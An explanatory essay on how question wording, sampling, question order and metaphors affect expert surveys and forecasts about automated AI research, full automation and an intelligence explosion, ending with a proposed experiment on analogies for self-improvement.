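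Press coverage overstated how convinced the researchers were. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) states that all but two of the 25 researchers said automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues write only that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as though it followed naturally from automation. The other two disliked the term. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

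The paper's abstract also differs from its results. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use. In the body, 20 people gave a clear answer on whether companies would release such systems, and 10 of them expected companies to keep them internal.

These counts don't estimate opinion across the field, and the authors don't claim to have found a consensus. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They looked for critics as well as believers, but most of these people already had some interest in the subject.

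The interview questions may also have influenced the answers. Before asking about an intelligence explosion, the interviewers asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year. They described it to anyone who didn't know it. Their next question mentioned a positive feedback loop. The paper also defines an intelligence explosion in two ways, as "exponential growth in AI capabilities" and as explosive growth beyond human comprehension. Someone could expect the first but not the second, since exponential growth may be slow. Because the interviewers did not vary the questions at random, nobody can tell how much the order or the definition affected the answers.

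### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, varies its survey questions at random. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its newest survey, conducted in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the researchers, taken together, gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding date for every occupation was 2098.

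The order of these dates is strange. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. So for any year,

probability of all occupations by then ≥ probability of all tasks by then,

and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. It has been much later in every edition. The older figures below come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, except for the 2016 date for occupations, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives as 122 years away.

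| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a difficult example may make full automation seem further away. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may estimate when employers will adopt the machines, although the question is only about when automation will be feasible. AI Impacts could separate some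 of these causes by asking about tasks after the same list of examples.

The result is also easy to misreport. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect but describes the earlier milestone as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Readers would expect that milestone to come before full automation. The gap is surprising because AI Impacts had asked about every task.

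If a forecaster assumes that recursive self-improvement starts at "human-level AI" and takes the date from a survey, the choice between two similar definitions moves the start by 56 years. A company can automate AI research long before machines can do surgery or retail work, so neither definition identifies when self-improvement could start. A survey could avoid the comparison with every human worker by asking about a list of research tasks.

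Another approach is to report the disagreement instead of choosing one of the dates. A reanalysis in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two sets of answers and gives a 20 per cent chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This summarises the researchers' answers more fairly than either date alone, but averaging inconsistent answers doesn't correct whatever made them inconsistent.

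### Opinions about an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also asks about an intelligence explosion. In 2023, respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022.

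In answer to a related question, researchers estimated the probability of dramatically faster technological progress after machines could do every task. Their median estimate was 20 per cent within two years of that point and 80 per cent within 30 years. A respondent can give all these answers consistently, because an argument may be sound even if its effect takes longer than two years. But quoting only one of the two figures would make the researchers sound like either sceptics (20 per cent) or firm believers (80 per cent).

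These answers came before the coding agents and company measurements of 2025 and 2026, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think now. They stayed the same in 2023 even though the forecast date for AI doing all tasks moved 13 years closer. Respondents seem to have changed their minds about when the process might start but not about what would follow. Small changes may not show in the published answers, because the median answer about the argument is given as a band 20 points wide.

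### Years, probabilities and examples

AI Impacts has a cleaner test of wording, which changes the format of the question but not the event. Half the respondents are given future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and estimate the probability that machines will have reached a milestone by each. The others are given probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent and estimate the number of years. In 2023, the date by which machines had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do all tasks was 34 years away with the first method and 17 with the second. The format alone moved the date from about 2040 to about 2057, a bigger change than the one between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

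Examples can have a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others that asked college graduates in different ways about the risk of AI destroying humanity. Estimates were far lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events, and answers to different versions differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and may be harder to influence.

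Not all changes of wording matter this much. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, in three ways:

- If the cause was any future advance in AI, the mean estimate was 16.2 per cent.
- If the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI, it was 19.4 per cent.
- If the cause was any advance in AI but the period was limited to the next 100 years, it was 14.4 per cent.

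These results are fairly close, but the second should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways advances in AI might cause such a disaster. Different people answered each version, and their estimates varied widely, but the groups were large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine, and a detailed story about a machine that rewrites itself might similarly raise forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

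A summary can also introduce a framing that the question did not have. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after an error involving a "metaprediction", a question that asks people to predict what other forecasters will say, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of a panel of AI experts. If every member of a panel thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening, the right answer to a question about what share of the panel will call it likely is 100 per cent. Reporting that figure as the chance of the event would turn a mild expectation into a certainty.

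Two versions of a question can get different answers because one adds relevant information, which is not a framing effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, gave it 8 per cent. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent when they were asked to assume that AI systems did better than human researchers on projects lasting a month. That assumption is relevant to the forecast, so their answers should change. In the comparison between years and probabilities, forecasters change their answers even though they learn nothing new about AI.

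### Who answers the question

Expectations also differ between groups. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 39 per cent of American adults and 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff and 5 per cent of American workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

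The staff may know more about what AI can do, but they also chose to work at an AI company and gain from its success, and their jobs may be easier to automate. Among respondents who used AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff and 26 per cent of the other adults said it could cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues' results are therefore some evidence that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs.

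According to Portfolio, about 10 per cent of the people invited to take the AI Impacts survey in 2024 replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because they now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample. Including more of them might have made the forecast dates earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes a newer poll that asked directly about recursive self-improvement. The website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 26 per cent said that recursive self-improvement already existed, 21 per cent expected it within two years, 35 per cent expected it in three to 25 years, and 3 per cent said it would never happen. The sample is too small to support many conclusions about the field. The poll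 also defined recursive self-improvement loosely, as a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. AlphaEvolve, which sped up the training of the models it uses, arguably meets the first part of this definition but not the second, so two researchers with the same view of the technology could give opposite answers.

### Metaphors

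In a 2011 experiment by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, people read a short text that described crime in a fictional city as either a beast or a virus, then suggested what the city should do about its rising crime. Those who read about a beast were a little under 20 percentage points more likely to suggest stronger law enforcement than those who read about a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues reported in 2014 that follow-up experiments showed no such effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted, and that the metaphors still had an effect when they accounted for this. Metaphors can apparently influence people's opinions, but the size of the effect seems to depend on the subject, the text and the answers people can choose from.

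Matthijs Maas's 2023 review of AI metaphors in policy lists 55 analogies for AI and discusses cases in which the choice of analogy affected the regulation of a technology. These cases show that analogies matter in legal and political arguments, but not how much, because a court or legislature may pick the analogy that suits a decision it already prefers.

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the metaphors Americans use for AI with how much they trust it. The best predictor of trust was how often someone used AI, followed by how warm and how competent their metaphor made AI seem. People who saw AI as more human-like also tended to trust it more, but this link was weaker. Metaphors such as "friend", "teacher" and "assistant" were associated with more trust, but so was "library", which is not human. People may therefore be responding more to how helpful AI seems than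 to how human it seems.

Including the particular metaphors improved the prediction only slightly, explaining an additional 3 per cent of the variation in trust and 2 per cent of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. *From tools to thieves* also does not establish whether metaphors lead people to trust AI or people who already trust AI choose friendly metaphors. Trust is different from expected ability, since someone who expects an AI system to improve itself very quickly may trust it less for that reason.

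### Testing an analogy for self-improvement

A direct test would give randomly assigned groups the same facts about an AI company's improvement loop but vary the analogy. One text could compare the loop to a chain reaction, another to a compiler that compiles itself, and a third to a student's education, while a fourth would have no analogy. Everyone would then estimate the chance that AI progress will become three times as fast within five years.

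Readers of the chain-reaction analogy also learn that, in some loops, a small difference near a threshold can decide whether growth continues. To separate the effect of this information from that of the analogy, a fifth group could read about the threshold in plain words. If their estimates matched those of the chain-reaction group, the information would probably explain the effect. If only the chain-reaction group gave higher estimates, the analogy itself would be the more likely cause.

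The experiment could also test two of the ways these arguments use the human mind, as a model of how the system works and as a model of its motives. Half of each group would read that the system thinks of better designs and wants to improve. The other half would read that it generates changes and keeps the ones that do better on a test. If the two halves gave different estimates, the human-like language would be affecting readers' conclusions, since both descriptions are of the same process.

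Such a study would need many participants. In the AI Impacts survey, individual estimates of the extinction risk had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. If estimates of acceleration varied as much, a researcher would need about

16 × (23 ÷ 5)² ≈ 340 people in each group

to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 points between two groups. Five groups would need about 1,700 people, more than AI Impacts had in its newest survey. A difference of 10 points would require only about 85 people in each group.

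A difference between the groups would show that an analogy can change people's opinions, but not which analogy is right. To learn that, the researchers could also ask each group for predictions they can check within a year, such as how much the best score on a capability index will rise, and compare the groups' accuracy. They would need to repeat this over several years, because if progress was fast in a single year, the analogy that made people expect fast progress would look best even if it hadn't helped them understand the process.
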